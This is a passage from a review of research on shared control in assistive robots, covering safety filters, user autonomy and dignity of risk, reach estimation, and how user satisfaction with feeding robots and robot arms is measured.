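The bigger obstacle to applying the result to assistive care is that a racing driver never wants to leave the track, so the filter's small corrections help the driver do what they already want. If the fork's user keeps pushing at the glass, the human-centred filter stops the fork more smoothly, but still stops it. The drivers also came from a university and could steer and brake continuously. Someone who sends a command every few seconds through a straw may find it harder to notice a series of small corrections and work out what caused them.

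### Offering a different goal

Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, filter the user's goal instead of the motion. If $g_u$ is the goal the user asked for, the robot looks for

$$g'=\arg\min_g\;d(g,g_u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad W(x,g)\le 0.$$

The function $d$ measures how different two goals are. $W$ is zero or negative only if the robot, starting from $x$ and using the skills it already has, would reach $g$ without a failure. A robot that stops safely and stays there does not pass this test, so the method counts the stalled fork as a failure. The robot does the calculation before it moves. If the original goal does not pass, the robot proposes the most similar goal that does, and the user accepts or refuses it.

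The researchers tested this only in simulation, with a vehicle in a narrow passage and an arm that had to lift a red mug, a red bowl or a brown bowl. A neural network estimated $W$. Its predictions were right about 95% of the time for the vehicle and 75% for the arm, though the arm's test cases were borderline. In 13% of those cases, the network predicted success when the arm would have failed. In these failures the gripper would have closed on nothing, but a robot working near someone's face would need far better predictions.

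The robot also needs to know what the user would consider similar. If the glass blocks a piece of chicken, the nearest reachable bite might be broccoli, which is a poor substitute for someone who dislikes it. Jeong and colleagues asked 20 people from two universities' laboratories which objects they would accept in place of another, for drinking soup or for sorting a kitchen by colour. When the robot used a language model or a measure trained on simulated preferences, its choices matched their answers 70% to 100% of the time. These figures overstate the quality of the suggestions, because they count as a match every case in which the original request was already safe. When the robot had to replace the red bowl, a simpler comparison of the objects' descriptions matched people's answers only 2% of the time for soup and 10% for sorting.

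Sometimes the user won't accept any alternative. When the request was for the red mug to drink soup from, 35% of the annotators would accept neither bowl. The user must be able to refuse the alternatives, and the robot then needs another way to respond.

With the stalled fork, both bites are reachable and only the route is blocked, so the robot could offer to go around the glass. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) describes a similar approach, a wheelchair add-on that stops the chair before a collision and plays spoken prompts to help the driver steer around the obstacle. The user still does the steering, which is valuable if they can. The Care-O-bot, a household robot discussed in the University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions*, leaves even more to the user. For example, it warns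 the user that the oven is on, but the user has to switch it off, which doesn't help someone who can't reach the oven.

### Letting the user feel the limit

Another possibility is to use the safety filter only as a warning. Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, calculate the safe command but don't send it to the robot. They turn its difference from the user's command into a force on the control stick:

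$$F=k\,(a_{\text{safe}}-u).$$

The constant $k$ sets how strong the force is. The robot obeys $u$, so the user can push through the resistance. If the fork worked this way, a user pushing at 5 centimetres per second from (0, 9) would feel a strong backward force, but the fork would still hit the glass 0.4 seconds later unless they eased off. The limit is then only advisory, and the proof that the robot stays in the safe set no longer applies.

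People want different amounts of resistance. A drone pilot might want an early, firm warning near pedestrians and a weak one near trees. Zhang and Tron let the user teach the system this by replaying a recorded flight and making the force stronger or weaker at a few moments. A Gaussian process, the same tool that estimates preferences for untried gaits, fills in the moments between. The software then adjusts two numbers, $k_1$ and $k_2$, in a version of the barrier condition for robots that have momentum:

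$$\ddot h+k_2\dot h+k_1h\ge 0.$$

The first number sets how much weight the filter gives to the distance from an obstacle, and the second sets how much it gives to the speed of approach. Together they affect when the user first feels the force and how quickly it grows. Each kind of obstacle can have its own pair of numbers.

In a simulated flight, learning separate pairs for two kinds of object reduced the mean squared difference between the generated force and the one the operator wanted by 23%, while learning a single pair for everything reduced it by 19%. Most of the difference remained, even though the researchers tested the method on the same flight it had learned from. In a demonstration with a real drone, the operator asked for a stronger force near one obstacle, a weaker force near another and none near a third, and the learned forces followed that pattern. Neither test measured whether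 people flew more safely or liked the result.

Zhang and Tron note that earlier researchers had used such forces on powered wheelchairs. But many users of assistive robots could not benefit from them. A sip-and-puff device has no stick to push back, and someone with little feeling in their hand may not notice the force. A force meant as feedback could also move a weak hand and so change the user's command. Letting the operator switch off the force near one obstacle is also easier to justify when the worst outcome is a damaged drone.

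Personalisation can go wrong in another way if the robot keeps adapting. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, consider an aircraft whose computer adjusts its help to the pilot's workload, which it estimates from the size and rate of change of the pilot's commands. Faulty help changes how the pilot behaves, and a system that learns what is normal from that behaviour will then adjust its limits to permit more of the faulty help. To prevent this, they run a model of the same pilot flying without assistance, take the limits from that model, and restrict how far the real flight can depart from it.

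They tested this in simulations of an F-16 fighter, with no human participants. The approach relies on a pilot who can fly safely alone, so the computer can always stop helping. A person who can't bring a fork to their mouth has no unassisted performance to use as a baseline, and switching off the help may leave the fork in a dangerous place. For a feeding robot, a better baseline might be the settings the user last deliberately confirmed.

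### Limits that depend on a guess

The glass is an obstacle whichever bite the user wants. Other limits depend on the user's goal, so a robot that infers the wrong goal can impose the wrong limits.

*A Barrier Pair Method for Safe Human-Robot Shared Autonomy* (He, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2021) describes a shared-autonomy system for a person who pushes directly on a robot arm. The robot uses a noisily rational user model to update its belief about which region the person wants to reach. It picks the most probable region and treats all others as forbidden, including the other possible goals.

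To get there, the robot follows a chain of *barrier pairs*. Each pair consists of a barrier function, which defines a safe set of joint positions and speeds, and a controller that keeps the arm inside that set even if the person pushes with up to a stated maximum force. The sets overlap, so the arm can pass from one to the next until it reaches the goal.

With the fork, a single push ahead and to the left would immediately put the bite on the right off-limits, although there is still a 29% chance that the user wants it. The controllers would also treat any push towards that bite as a disturbance and resist it. But the push still counts as evidence about the user's goal, so a user who persists can change the robot's estimate, and the limits with it. The real obstacles stay off-limits throughout, so a wrong guess blocks the user without permitting a collision.

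He and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated arm with two joints and three possible goals. The operator used a keyboard to apply a small force in one of eight directions. Some of the first pushes were ambiguous, but the robot inferred the goal before the arm entered a wrong region. One demonstration is little evidence of how often the robot would manage this with a tired user and a crowded table. It would be safer to forbid only real hazards and only penalize movement toward the other bite.

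A wrong guess is more dangerous when the robot uses it to relax a limit, as a *belief-space safety filter* is designed to do. An ordinary filter that protects people has to guard against anything a person might do next, which can leave the robot unable to move. A belief-space filter keeps track of what the person is probably doing and guards only against movements that fit a sufficiently probable explanation of that behavior.

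Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, studied a simulated car that meets someone crossing the road. The car doesn't know whether the person is a pedestrian or a faster Segway rider, or where they are going. It stops guarding against a type of person once it estimates that type's probability at below 20%. In 1,000 runs against a simulated person who moved in deliberately confusing ways, the car stayed safe in 94.3% of them and completed its task in 99.8%. With an otherwise similar safety filter that didn't use these probabilities, the figures were 77.7% and 37.6%.

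Hu then examined how much of the remaining danger came from bad inference. In another 20,000 runs, the car's inference failed 475 times, and 338 of those runs (about 71%) were unsafe. Of the 19,525 runs where the inference worked, 100 (about 0.5%) were unsafe.

Hu's remedy is a classifier trained to predict, before the encounter, whether the inference can be trusted. It rejected about 5% of starting situations. Among 20,000 runs from the situations it accepted, 107 were unsafe, down from 438 without the classifier. A statistical bound based on these results gives 99.999% confidence that at least 99.2% of such runs are safe, compared with 97.3% without the classifier. If the classifier rejects a situation, the system either switches to a stricter filter or returns control to the human driver.

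The inference in this study was about another road user, not the person giving the commands. A feeding robot has a similar problem when it predicts whether the user will lean forward for the bite or turn to speak to someone. If it predicts that turning is unlikely and stops guarding against it, the fork could hit the user's cheek. Hu's check would help, but returning control to someone with a sip-and-puff device while the fork is near their face could make things worse, so the stricter filter is the better choice. The bound is also an average over many simulated encounters with one kind of person, so it gives no assurance about a particular user whose movements differ from those in the simulation, as the movements of someone with spasms probably would.

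### What pushing against a limit means

If the user keeps pushing towards the glass, they may want to go there and may be happy to nudge the glass aside with the fork. The limit may also be wrong, because someone has removed the glass or the camera gave the wrong position for it. Or the user may be pushing unintentionally.

*Feature determination from powered wheelchair user joystick input characteristics* lists candidate measurements that might reveal the last of these. Tremor would show up as regular oscillations of the joystick, involuntary movement as sudden jerks, fatigue as increasingly irregular motion, and stiffness or weakness as a bias in one direction. A steady spasm would be especially hard to recognise because it looks like a determined push.

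The usual user model makes this worse by counting each command as fresh evidence. At 50 updates a second, a one-second spasm supplies 50 matching readings, and the robot becomes almost certain of a wish the user doesn't have. A robot should therefore never loosen a limit just because someone pushes harder or longer. It can check the camera again and then ask the user, preferably through a channel other than the control they are pushing. A user who replies that the glass is gone is correcting the robot's information, not agreeing to take a risk.

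### Who may loosen a limit?

Canal and colleagues would not let users change the safety level, but many people who work on disability would object to a blanket rule. They use the term *dignity of risk* for the idea that a person's self-respect depends partly on the freedom to take reasonable risks. The idea developed from work in Sweden in the late 1960s, when Bengt Nirje formed a group in which people with and without intellectual disabilities planned outings together.

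A teacher interviewed for *Theorizing the Role of Sex Educators* said that most people make mistakes in relationships and learn from them, while people with disabilities are often protected from making any. A robot that refuses to let its user try hotter soup or a faster arm speed could be applying the same double standard. In *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) point out that several groups shape a robot and can disagree about what benefits the disabled person who will use it.

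*Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance* (2025) found this disagreement in interviews about intelligent assistive technology. Some people with dementia wanted more independence even if it made them less safe, whereas many family caregivers were willing to restrict their relatives' independence and privacy to protect them. Other people with dementia preferred to rely on human help because they feared accidents. Loosening or tightening the limits for everyone would therefore serve some users badly.

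Strict limits can also give people freedom they would not otherwise have. How and colleagues note that older adults with cognitive impairments may not be allowed a powered wheelchair because others consider it unsafe. For them, a chair that prevents collisions may be the only one available. In *SWADAPT1*, Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues (2021) recruited regular wheelchair drivers with neurological disabilities and compared driving with and without an anti-collision module on three circuits. Their main measure was the number of collisions, which is sensible but doesn't show whether the module blocked something the driver had good reason to do. Drivers already manage risk themselves, generally keeping fairly constant safety margins and slowing down when the risk seems greater, according to *A Driving Behaviour Model of Electrical Wheelchair Users* (2016).

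The strongest reason for letting users loosen some limits is that refusing a request has risks too. One of the people who helped develop FEAST needs the robot to put food inside the mouth. A designer who banned this as too dangerous would leave that person dependent on a caregiver for every bite. The manufacturer still has an incentive to be cautious, because it is responsible for the robot's safety but does not suffer when a user misses a meal.

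Who should decide depends largely on who could get hurt. The user should be able to accept the risk if the only likely harm is a spilled drink, but the user's consent is not enough if the arm could hit a care worker. Pressing on skin that has no feeling is a harder case, because the user bears the harm but can't notice it in time to stop. It would make sense to set that limit beforehand with a clinician. Consent is also difficult when someone has advanced dementia and may be unable to understand the risk, but slow or effortful communication doesn't mean that a person can't understand it.

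A user who is willing to relax a safety limit still needs to know what they are agreeing to. Suppose the robot offers to reduce the margin around the glass from 1 centimetre to half a centimetre. The user may not realise from those numbers that a camera error would then be more likely to send the fork into the glass. The robot should ask whether it is all right if the glass gets knocked over, and apply a "yes" to that glass and that meal only.

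## How much should the robot leave to the user?

Users may not share roboticists' usual view that giving the user less to do is progress. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) gave an early sign of this. Ten people with spinal cord injuries, each randomly assigned to a manual or an autonomous mode, used a robot arm for one or two hours a week over three weeks. In the manual mode, the user directed every movement and turn of the gripper. In the autonomous mode, the user clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm reached out and grasped it.

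The participants had to fetch six everyday objects from two shelves, one at counter height and one near the floor. Most could not pick up any of the objects unaided. By the end of the study, practice had made the manual group about as fast as the autonomous group, but the autonomous group needed much less effort. However, *Clinical Activities*, a summary by the same team at UCF's Assistive Robotics Lab, reports that the autonomous group was still faster with objects on the low shelf.

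The saving in effort did not make people more satisfied. Kim, Hazlett and colleagues' earlier account of the study, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, gives scores from a questionnaire about how a device affects its user's life, on a scale from −3 to 3. The manual group averaged 2.19 and the autonomous group 2.00, a small gap given the autonomous group's standard deviation of 0.67. The scores are reasonable evidence that autonomy brought no large gain in satisfaction, but weak evidence that it lowered it.

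The team offered two explanations. The first, reported in the University of Central Florida's *Robotic Arm's Big Flaw*, is that the autonomous mode was "too easy". John Bricout, a social work researcher on the team, said that people get frustrated when a task is too hard and bored when it is not hard enough. The second is that people forgive their own mistakes more readily than a robot's. In the autonomous group, satisfaction fell steeply as the number of clicks rose, with a correlation of −0.90, compared with −0.30 in the manual group. When the autonomous arm worked at its best, the two groups were about equally satisfied.

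These explanations lead to different designs, because a more reliable robot would solve the problem if the cause is the robot's failures but not if it is boredom. The study had ten participants, each assigned to one mode, so it could not show which explanation is right.

### Wheelchair users who tried both

*Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared manual control with one form of shared control, and the same 12 people tried both. With shared control, the user steered the arm towards an object until its camera recognised a printed marker, then tapped the screen to let the robot do the precise part. Participants fetched and filled a cup in one task and made popcorn in the other.

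Shared control roughly halved the median workload score, from 50 to 25 out of 100 for the popcorn task and from 40 to 23 for the drink task. It also made some steps far more likely to succeed. People opened a cabinet in 39% of manual attempts and in over 90% of attempts with the robot's help. Yet six people preferred shared control, five preferred manual control and one liked both equally.

Both explanations for Kim's result came up in the interviews. Some people enjoyed practising and tried to "beat" the robot's time. Others trusted manual control more because the robot sometimes could not find a path. Those who preferred shared control liked not having to think through every step, particularly when they were tired or distracted. All 12 participants were new to robot arms, and one predicted that the novelty of steering would wear off for tasks such as getting a drink for a visiting friend.

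### A middle level of automation

In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024) tested a system in which the robot proposes movements and the user decides whether to make them. The software suggests a direction that is useful in the current situation. This movement may combine several degrees of freedom, such as a curve towards a box. Smart glasses show the suggestion as an arrow, and the user either drives the arm along it or switches to another suggestion.

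The researchers set up the arm at a rehabilitation trade fair in Düsseldorf and recruited 24 wheelchair users aged 19 to 68. Twenty had limited arm and hand function, three had none and one reported full function. Sixteen people started with head movements and eight with a joystick, and 16 of the 24 also tried large push-buttons. Over 81 trials, they used the arm to move boxes from a shelf to a basket.

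Everyone completed the task, and neither completion times nor the number of switches differed significantly between the three devices. Most people found the control strenuous at first and easier after a little practice. They mainly struggled to predict what the arm would do when they followed an arrow, especially if the movement was curved or included a rotation. Some wanted the option to steer manually when no suggestion was right. People who already used a robot arm with an ordinary joystick had trouble adapting, so suggestions can interfere with a skill the user already has.

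Afterwards, participants rated how much automation they would like, from none at 0 to complete at 10. The most common answer was 5, the other answers were spread fairly evenly over the lower levels, and nobody chose the highest levels. Participants said they wanted to stay independent of technical devices but agreed that some automation would be useful or even essential. They had just used a system near the middle of the scale and had not tried a fully automatic one, so their answers are preferences in principle.

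### When steering is very hard

The results differ when manual control is barely usable. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) studied 30 healthy adults in pairs. Each person controlled one robot in a simulated kitchen, and each pair had ten minutes to serve both partners the right food and drink. An eye tracker followed their gaze, and electrodes on the scalp picked up brain signals as they imagined a movement to the left or right. They could cancel a wrong choice by clenching their jaw.

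Each pair tried three levels of autonomy in random order:

- *Assisted teleoperation*: the user drove the robot by looking at direction controls, selected objects by gaze and chose actions with brain signals.
- *Shared autonomy*: the user looked at a place on the map and the robot drove there, but the user still selected the objects and actions.
- *Full automation*: the user chose a meal and a drink with brain signals, and the robot did everything else.

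The researchers measured success, time, workload, ease of use and *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results.

| Level | Successful runs | Average completion time | Average time spent giving a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted teleoperation | 2 of 15 | 483 seconds | 250 seconds |
| Shared autonomy | 12 of 15 | 425 seconds | 143 seconds |
| Full automation | 10 of 15 | 151 seconds | 17 seconds |

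Participants generally preferred full automation and rated it the easiest to use and the least work, but they wanted more feedback and a way to intervene. Their sense of agency seemed somewhat stronger with shared autonomy, but the difference from full automation was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.065).

The difference in success between these two levels was not significant either, so the paper doesn't support the headline of a news report by Setionago (2026), *Brain-controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload with users*. The two levels also used different sensors to select objects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy. Full automation chose the food using software that decoded brain signals, which was right only 59% of the time in tests, where guessing would give 50%. Shared autonomy used the more dependable eye tracker. None of the fully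 automated runs reached the time limit, so all five failures must have been wrong deliveries. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that selecting the food by gaze might have changed the result.

This group may have liked automation more than Kim's participants did because healthy volunteers care less about control than people who depend on a robot every day. The difficulty of steering is at least as good an explanation. Kim's manual users became nearly as fast as the robot, whereas steering in the simulated kitchen usually failed.

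### Control without steering

In *shared autonomy* systems that blend the user's commands with the robot's, giving the robot a larger share of control tends to weaken the user's sense of agency. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people from the general population use a robot arm to grasp objects while the robot's share of control was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. As the share rose, the arm took shorter paths but people felt less in control. In some runs with a high share, though, the arm took a nearly direct path and people still rated their agency neutral or better. The researchers suggest that people notice the angle between the movement they command and the one the arm makes, which a robot could monitor as it works.

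People can also feel in charge of a robot they aren't steering. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people at a university to imagine using four household robots and rate their sense of agency on a five-point scale. In the researchers' statistical model, sense of agency was about 0.9 points lower for a robot that the user had taught and that then worked alone than for one the user drove. It was about 1.9 points lower for a robot programmed by its manufacturer and 2.0 points lower for one driven by a remote operator. Sense of agency therefore depended more on who decided what the robot did than on who moved it.

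This suggests that people who find steering exhausting could decide how a meal should go and leave the movements to the robot. But the respondents wanted more direct control when the stakes were higher, such as when preparing a snack for a child with allergies. They were rating descriptions, though, and might feel differently after watching a robot misapply what they had taught it.

### Estimating what the user can reach

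When a user steers a robot arm, they control the movement, but the robot does the reaching. A robot that works alongside the user's own arm has to decide how much of the physical movement to leave to them. *Over-assistance* is help with something the person could have done. In rehabilitation, it can contribute to *learned non-use*, in which people stop using a limb that can still move. *Under-assistance* leaves the person with something they can't do, or can't do safely.

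In *Knowing When Not to Help*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both by estimating which arm positions a person can reach. They describe a position $q$ by four angles, three at the shoulder and one at the elbow. A function $f(q;z)$, called the *reachability field*, is positive for positions the person can reach, negative for those they can't and zero on the boundary. The code $z$ is a list of 16 numbers that represents one person's pattern of limitations.

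The field starts with a lower and upper limit for each joint, then adds or subtracts smooth bumps that each involve two joints, because one joint's range can depend on another's position. For example, someone may be able to straighten their elbow with the arm low but not with it raised.

To learn about a new user, the robot asks them to attempt a position and records only whether they succeed. The probability of success is

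$$P(\text{success}\mid q,z)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-f(q;z)/\gamma\big)},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how blurred the boundary is. A position exactly on the boundary has a 50% chance of success. If $f/\gamma$ is 2 the chance is 88%, and if it is −2 the chance is 12%.

The robot compares each result with a large collection of simulated users, whose limitations are based on medical literature and a muscle model. Suppose it is considering only two of them, one with an 88% chance of reaching a certain position and one with a 12% chance. If the robot starts by considering them equally likely and the real user reaches the position, Bayes' rule raises its belief that the user resembles the more capable one to 88%. Liu and colleagues give each result less than its full weight so that a few attempts can't make the robot overconfident. With half weight, the belief would rise to only 73%.

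Ideally, the robot would ask for the position whose outcome reveals most about $z$. In practice, it averages the chance of success over all the simulated users, weighted by its belief in each, to get $\bar p(q)$. It then picks the position with the least predictable result:

$$H(q)=-\bar p\log_2\bar p-(1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p).$$

This is 1 bit when success and failure are equally likely and 0.47 bits when the chance of success is 90%. The robot also skips positions that are far from the estimated boundary or close to ones it has already tried.

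Liu and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of positions in either the estimated or the true range that are in both. A perfect estimate would score 1. The average score across 20 computational test users reached about 0.50 within 20 queries and 0.65 after 100. If the two ranges are the same size, a score of 0.50 means that the user cannot reach a third of the positions in the estimated range, and that the estimate leaves out a third of the positions the user can reach.

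A better initial estimate helps a lot. In a separate test, a language model generated this estimate from a written description of the user's condition, and the overlap after 20 queries was 0.80, compared with 0.54 without the description.

Twenty queries can still be a burden, because each is a physical attempt rather than a press of a button. The method also chooses positions that the person has an even chance of reaching, so if its predictions are accurate, about half the attempts will fail, which could be discouraging or painful. The researchers want to reduce the number of queries to fewer than ten.

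### Making a sandwich

Liu and colleagues then tested the estimates with ten students, who wore resistance bands to imitate impaired arm movement. After 20 queries, each student made a sandwich from bread, mustard, lettuce and cheese, which a robot arm could move around the table. The students tried four kinds of help:

- The robot underestimated their reach and put ingredients too close.
- It overestimated their reach and put ingredients too far away.
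- It always moved ingredients close, whatever the student could reach.
- It moved only what it predicted was out of reach, and put it at the edge of the estimated range.

With the last kind, students retrieved all four ingredients and rated their physical engagement at 3.6 out of 5. This was the highest rating of the four conditions, and significantly higher than when the robot always helped or put things too close. Students rated the physical demand as moderate, at 3.4 out of 5. Completion times did not differ significantly between the conditions.

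An overlap of around 0.50 was therefore enough to be useful in this task, perhaps because making a sandwich requires only a few of the positions an arm can take. But the participants were healthy students who wore bands that resisted their movement without causing spasms, numbness or joint pain, and they took the bands off afterwards. They also had little to lose by stretching for an ingredient. Students could feel "engaged" without being satisfied, and someone who has to reach for every meal might rate the same effort quite differently.

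### Is the effort worth it?

Leaving part of a task to users gives them agency and can help them keep the abilities they have, but the second benefit applies only if the task exercises those abilities. Leaning forward for a bite uses the neck and trunk, so a robot that always brings the fork all the way to the mouth may take away useful movement. Steering the fork with a joystick does little for a weak shoulder, so the main reasons to leave steering to the user are agency and practice with the controls.

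Fatigue, pain and time, however, are reasons to leave less to the user. Styler and colleagues planned a single six-hour session, but their first five participants became so tired that the researchers split it into two visits and shortened the tasks. At home, energy spent on making breakfast isn't available for work or seeing friends. One of Styler's participants would use the arm when alone, but would rather ask a caregiver who was "right there" because it was quicker.

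Wanting independence can lead a user to accept more help from the robot as well as less. A person who lets the robot fetch the cereal may eat without a caregiver and have the strength to go out afterwards. The robot can't tell from the user's range of motion how much help to give, because that depends on what else the user wants to do that day.

### Why the right division changes

The right balance between user and robot control can shift within hours. One of Styler's participants said that the robot's help would matter most on days when he wasn't feeling his best. Over months or years, a progressive disease such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis can take away the movements that manual control requires. Kim's colleague Aman Behal suggested that the autonomous mode, though unpopular in their study, might suit people with more advanced disease. Users who are recovering may be able to take on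 more of the control themselves.

Liu and colleagues simulated fatigue by tightening the students' bands during a second task, grasping a cube. If a student failed, the robot asked for more attempts, updated its estimate and moved the cube closer. They demonstrated this process but made no comparison to show how much the updating helped.

Old evidence can slow such a change. In the example with two simulated users, suppose a morning of successful reaches has made the robot 99% sure that the user is the abler one. If the user then tires, one failed reach lowers this belief to 93%, a second to 64% and a third to 20%. The tired user has to fail three times before the robot considers them unlikely to manage. A robot should therefore give less weight to results from earlier in the day.

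A robot that records only success or failure counts a painful reach the same as an easy one. If a user with a sore shoulder reaches the cup every time, the robot will keep putting it in the same place. Signs of difficulty in the control signals, such as frequent mode changes, might help, but Nejati Javaremi and Argall found that such measures differ between people with and without spinal cord injuries. A threshold based on uninjured volunteers could therefore trigger assistance at the wrong time.

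The simplest remedy is to let users change the amount of help themselves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, customised a robot arm's assistance, and all settled on a setting. An adjustable level also helps when something goes wrong, according to *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, 2025), which describes a system that one man used for ten meals at home.

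People may not bother to adjust the robot's share of control, even when they can. Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial for it, which started at 50%. In more than half of the trials, the average setting stayed at or near 50%, and in two-thirds, the participant didn't touch the dial during the trial. The researchers suspect that the starting value influenced people and that using the dial while steering was too demanding. This would be even harder with a sip-and-puff device, so it would be better to offer users a few familiar settings before a task, such as one for tired days.

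A robot can also detect too little help more easily than too much. It can see the user fail to reach a cup. But if it always puts the cup within easy reach, every attempt succeeds, even after the user has regained some movement and could manage something harder. To find out whether the user still needs as much help, the robot would have to leave the cup slightly further away now and then, with the user's agreement.

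## How is user satisfaction measured, and how far can the results be trusted?

Satisfaction is a person's own judgement of how well a device serves them, so researchers have to ask about it or infer it from what the person does. Speed, errors and success are easier to record but may not match what the user cares about. Nanavati and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and found that researchers often assume users want the robot to do well on whatever the study measures. They point to earlier work in which that assumption was wrong.

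### Questionnaires, rankings and continued use

Researchers have several ways to find out what users think, and each leaves something out:

| Method | What people do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | Rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance | Whether the result was worth the work |
| System Usability Scale (SUS) | Agree or disagree with ten statements about how easy a system is to learn and use | Whether they need the system at all |
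| QUEST | Rate a device's weight, comfort, safety and other features, and services such as repairs | How the device affects the rest of their life |
| PIADS | Rate how a device has changed their competence, adaptability and self-esteem | Which feature caused the change |
| Preference ranking | Put two or more systems in order | Whether any of them is good enough to use |
| Interview | Explain their opinion in their own words | How common that opinion is |
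| Continued use | Keep using the device or give it up | Why they did so |

The six NASA-TLX scales each run from 0 to 100, and researchers often average them. The average can hide a serious problem. Someone who rates physical demand at 90 and everything else at 10 gets a score of 23, well below the typical 37. A person who tires easily could refuse the device because of the physical demand alone.

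The SUS also produces a score from 0 to 100, but it isn't a percentage. A person who answers every question neutrally gives a system 50, which is a poor result because the average system scores about 68.

QUEST, the Quebec User Evaluation of Satisfaction with Assistive Technology, has eight items about the device and four about related services. It suits prototypes less well than products people already own, because prototypes have no repair service to rate. Kim's team compared manual and autonomous control using PIADS, the Psychosocial Impact of Assistive Devices Scale, on which a score of 0 means no change. People need to live with a device before they can say how it has changed them, so their answers after an hour in a laboratory are mostly predictions.

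Rankings force people to choose, but an average rank can hide disagreement. It would have done so with BarrierIK, where one group preferred the most protective condition and another preferred the least protective. Continued use is the most convincing sign that users find a device worthwhile, but people may stop using a device they like because their disease has progressed or the caregiver who set it up has left. They may also keep a poor device because they have nothing better.

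### Six people eat with a robot

Nanavati's team tested its feeding robot with five people with motor impairments and one community researcher, a man with quadriplegia who worked on the project and co-wrote the paper. All six need a caregiver's help to eat. Each chose their own meal. The five participants ate in an office or conference room, and the community researcher ate in a cafeteria. They selected each bite in a camera image on a phone or tablet, which they controlled by voice, touch, stylus or mouth joystick. The robot then speared the bite and brought it to their mouth.

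| Person | Median time per bite (min:s) | Successful attempts to pick up food | Interventions by researchers | NASA-TLX | SUS grade (C is average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 2:26 | 79% | 1 | 17.5 | D |
| Participant 2 | 1:10 | 65% | 10 | 29.2 | C |
| Participant 3 | 1:00 | 69% | 7 | 38.3 | F |
| Participant 4 | 1:10 | 88% | 3 | 20.0 | A+ |
| Participant 5 | 1:15 | 79% | 1 | 19.2 | B+ |
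| Community researcher | 1:41 | 78% | 2 | 19.2 | A |

The person with the fastest bites gave the system an F, and the person with the lowest workload gave it a D. The man who gave the F can sometimes feed himself with his own equipment, so he was comparing the robot with a method that already worked for him, while most of the others were comparing it with being fed. He thought the robot would help people who couldn't use such equipment. The man who gave the D used an earlier, slower version of the robot and controlled it by voice, which he couldn't do while chewing. His workload may have been low partly because he spent so much of the meal waiting.

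Even the fastest of these meals was slow compared with the 18 to 30 seconds per bite that people without disabilities take. The users still generally rated the robot above their caregivers for control and independence. The community researcher said that a meal would take him "3 times as long", but that he wouldn't be frustrated the way he sometimes is when other people feed him.

Users gave these ratings after trying the robot with researchers present. The users dealt with 47 problems themselves, such as missed bites and mistaken taps, but the researchers stepped in 24 times to move a plate, straighten the fork or restart software. The researchers also didn't introduce the customisation and manual steering features, because a community researcher had pointed out that users focus on a device's core features at first.

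### Ten meals at home

The community researcher then used the robot at home for two meals a day over five days, with all its features available. He spent some days in his wheelchair and others in bed. He fed himself at all ten meals, and an occupational therapist judged that his independence while eating had risen from "dependent" to "supervision", which means a caregiver stays on standby.

The robot could not have done this alone. Without help, it picked up at least 80% of the bites in only five of the ten meals and brought at least 80% to his mouth in six. When it failed, he steered the arm himself. Steering it to his mouth took many separate movements, so he changed the arm's resting position until he only had to turn one joint. When reflections from his forehead interfered with the face detector, he had a caregiver put a cap on him.

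The interviews showed how much his satisfaction depended on the occasion, which a single score for the week would not have shown. He met three of the five goals he had set himself: eating in front of the television, eating with a caregiver, and eating while a caregiver did other work. He could not eat breakfast or a snack while working, because he had to watch the robot and he types by dictation, which is impossible with a full mouth. He enjoyed using the robot at dinner, when he had time. He would not use it for ramen, and he expected that his caregivers would rather feed him themselves if setup took too long, which he thought reasonable.

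The researchers' presence also changed how he ate. If they had not been waiting, he said, he would have taken a bite, worked for half an hour and then taken another. As a co-author, he may also have judged the robot more kindly than a stranger would, a possible bias the team acknowledges. But he had time to discover workarounds and frustrations that users would probably miss in a single meal.

### A week with the Obi3

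*Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device* (Fairman, 2026) reports a larger home trial of a commercial feeder. Of the 50 people enrolled, 42 completed the study: 15 users with severe impairments in both arms, 14 caregivers and 13 professionals, nearly all occupational therapists. The users were 7 to 67 years old and had conditions such as cerebral palsy, Rett syndrome and muscular dystrophy. They kept the device for a week and ate at least five meals with it.

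The Obi3 received an average SUS score of 82.8 from the nine users aged 15 or over, 85.2 from caregivers and 85.0 from professionals. Eight of the nine users scored it above the benchmark of 68, and one gave it 47.5. Nobody reported an injury or a malfunction.

The biggest change was on a scale of self-feeding impairment from 0 (no problem) to 4 (complete impairment), where the users' average fell from 3.80 to 0.60. Their arms cannot have recovered in a week, so the second rating must describe how they ate with the device. The result shows that the Obi3 can bring food to people who can't lift a spoon, but not that it does so better than another feeder. The scale is part of the device's own assessment form, nobody has published a test of its validity, and the therapists who filled it in were participants in the study.

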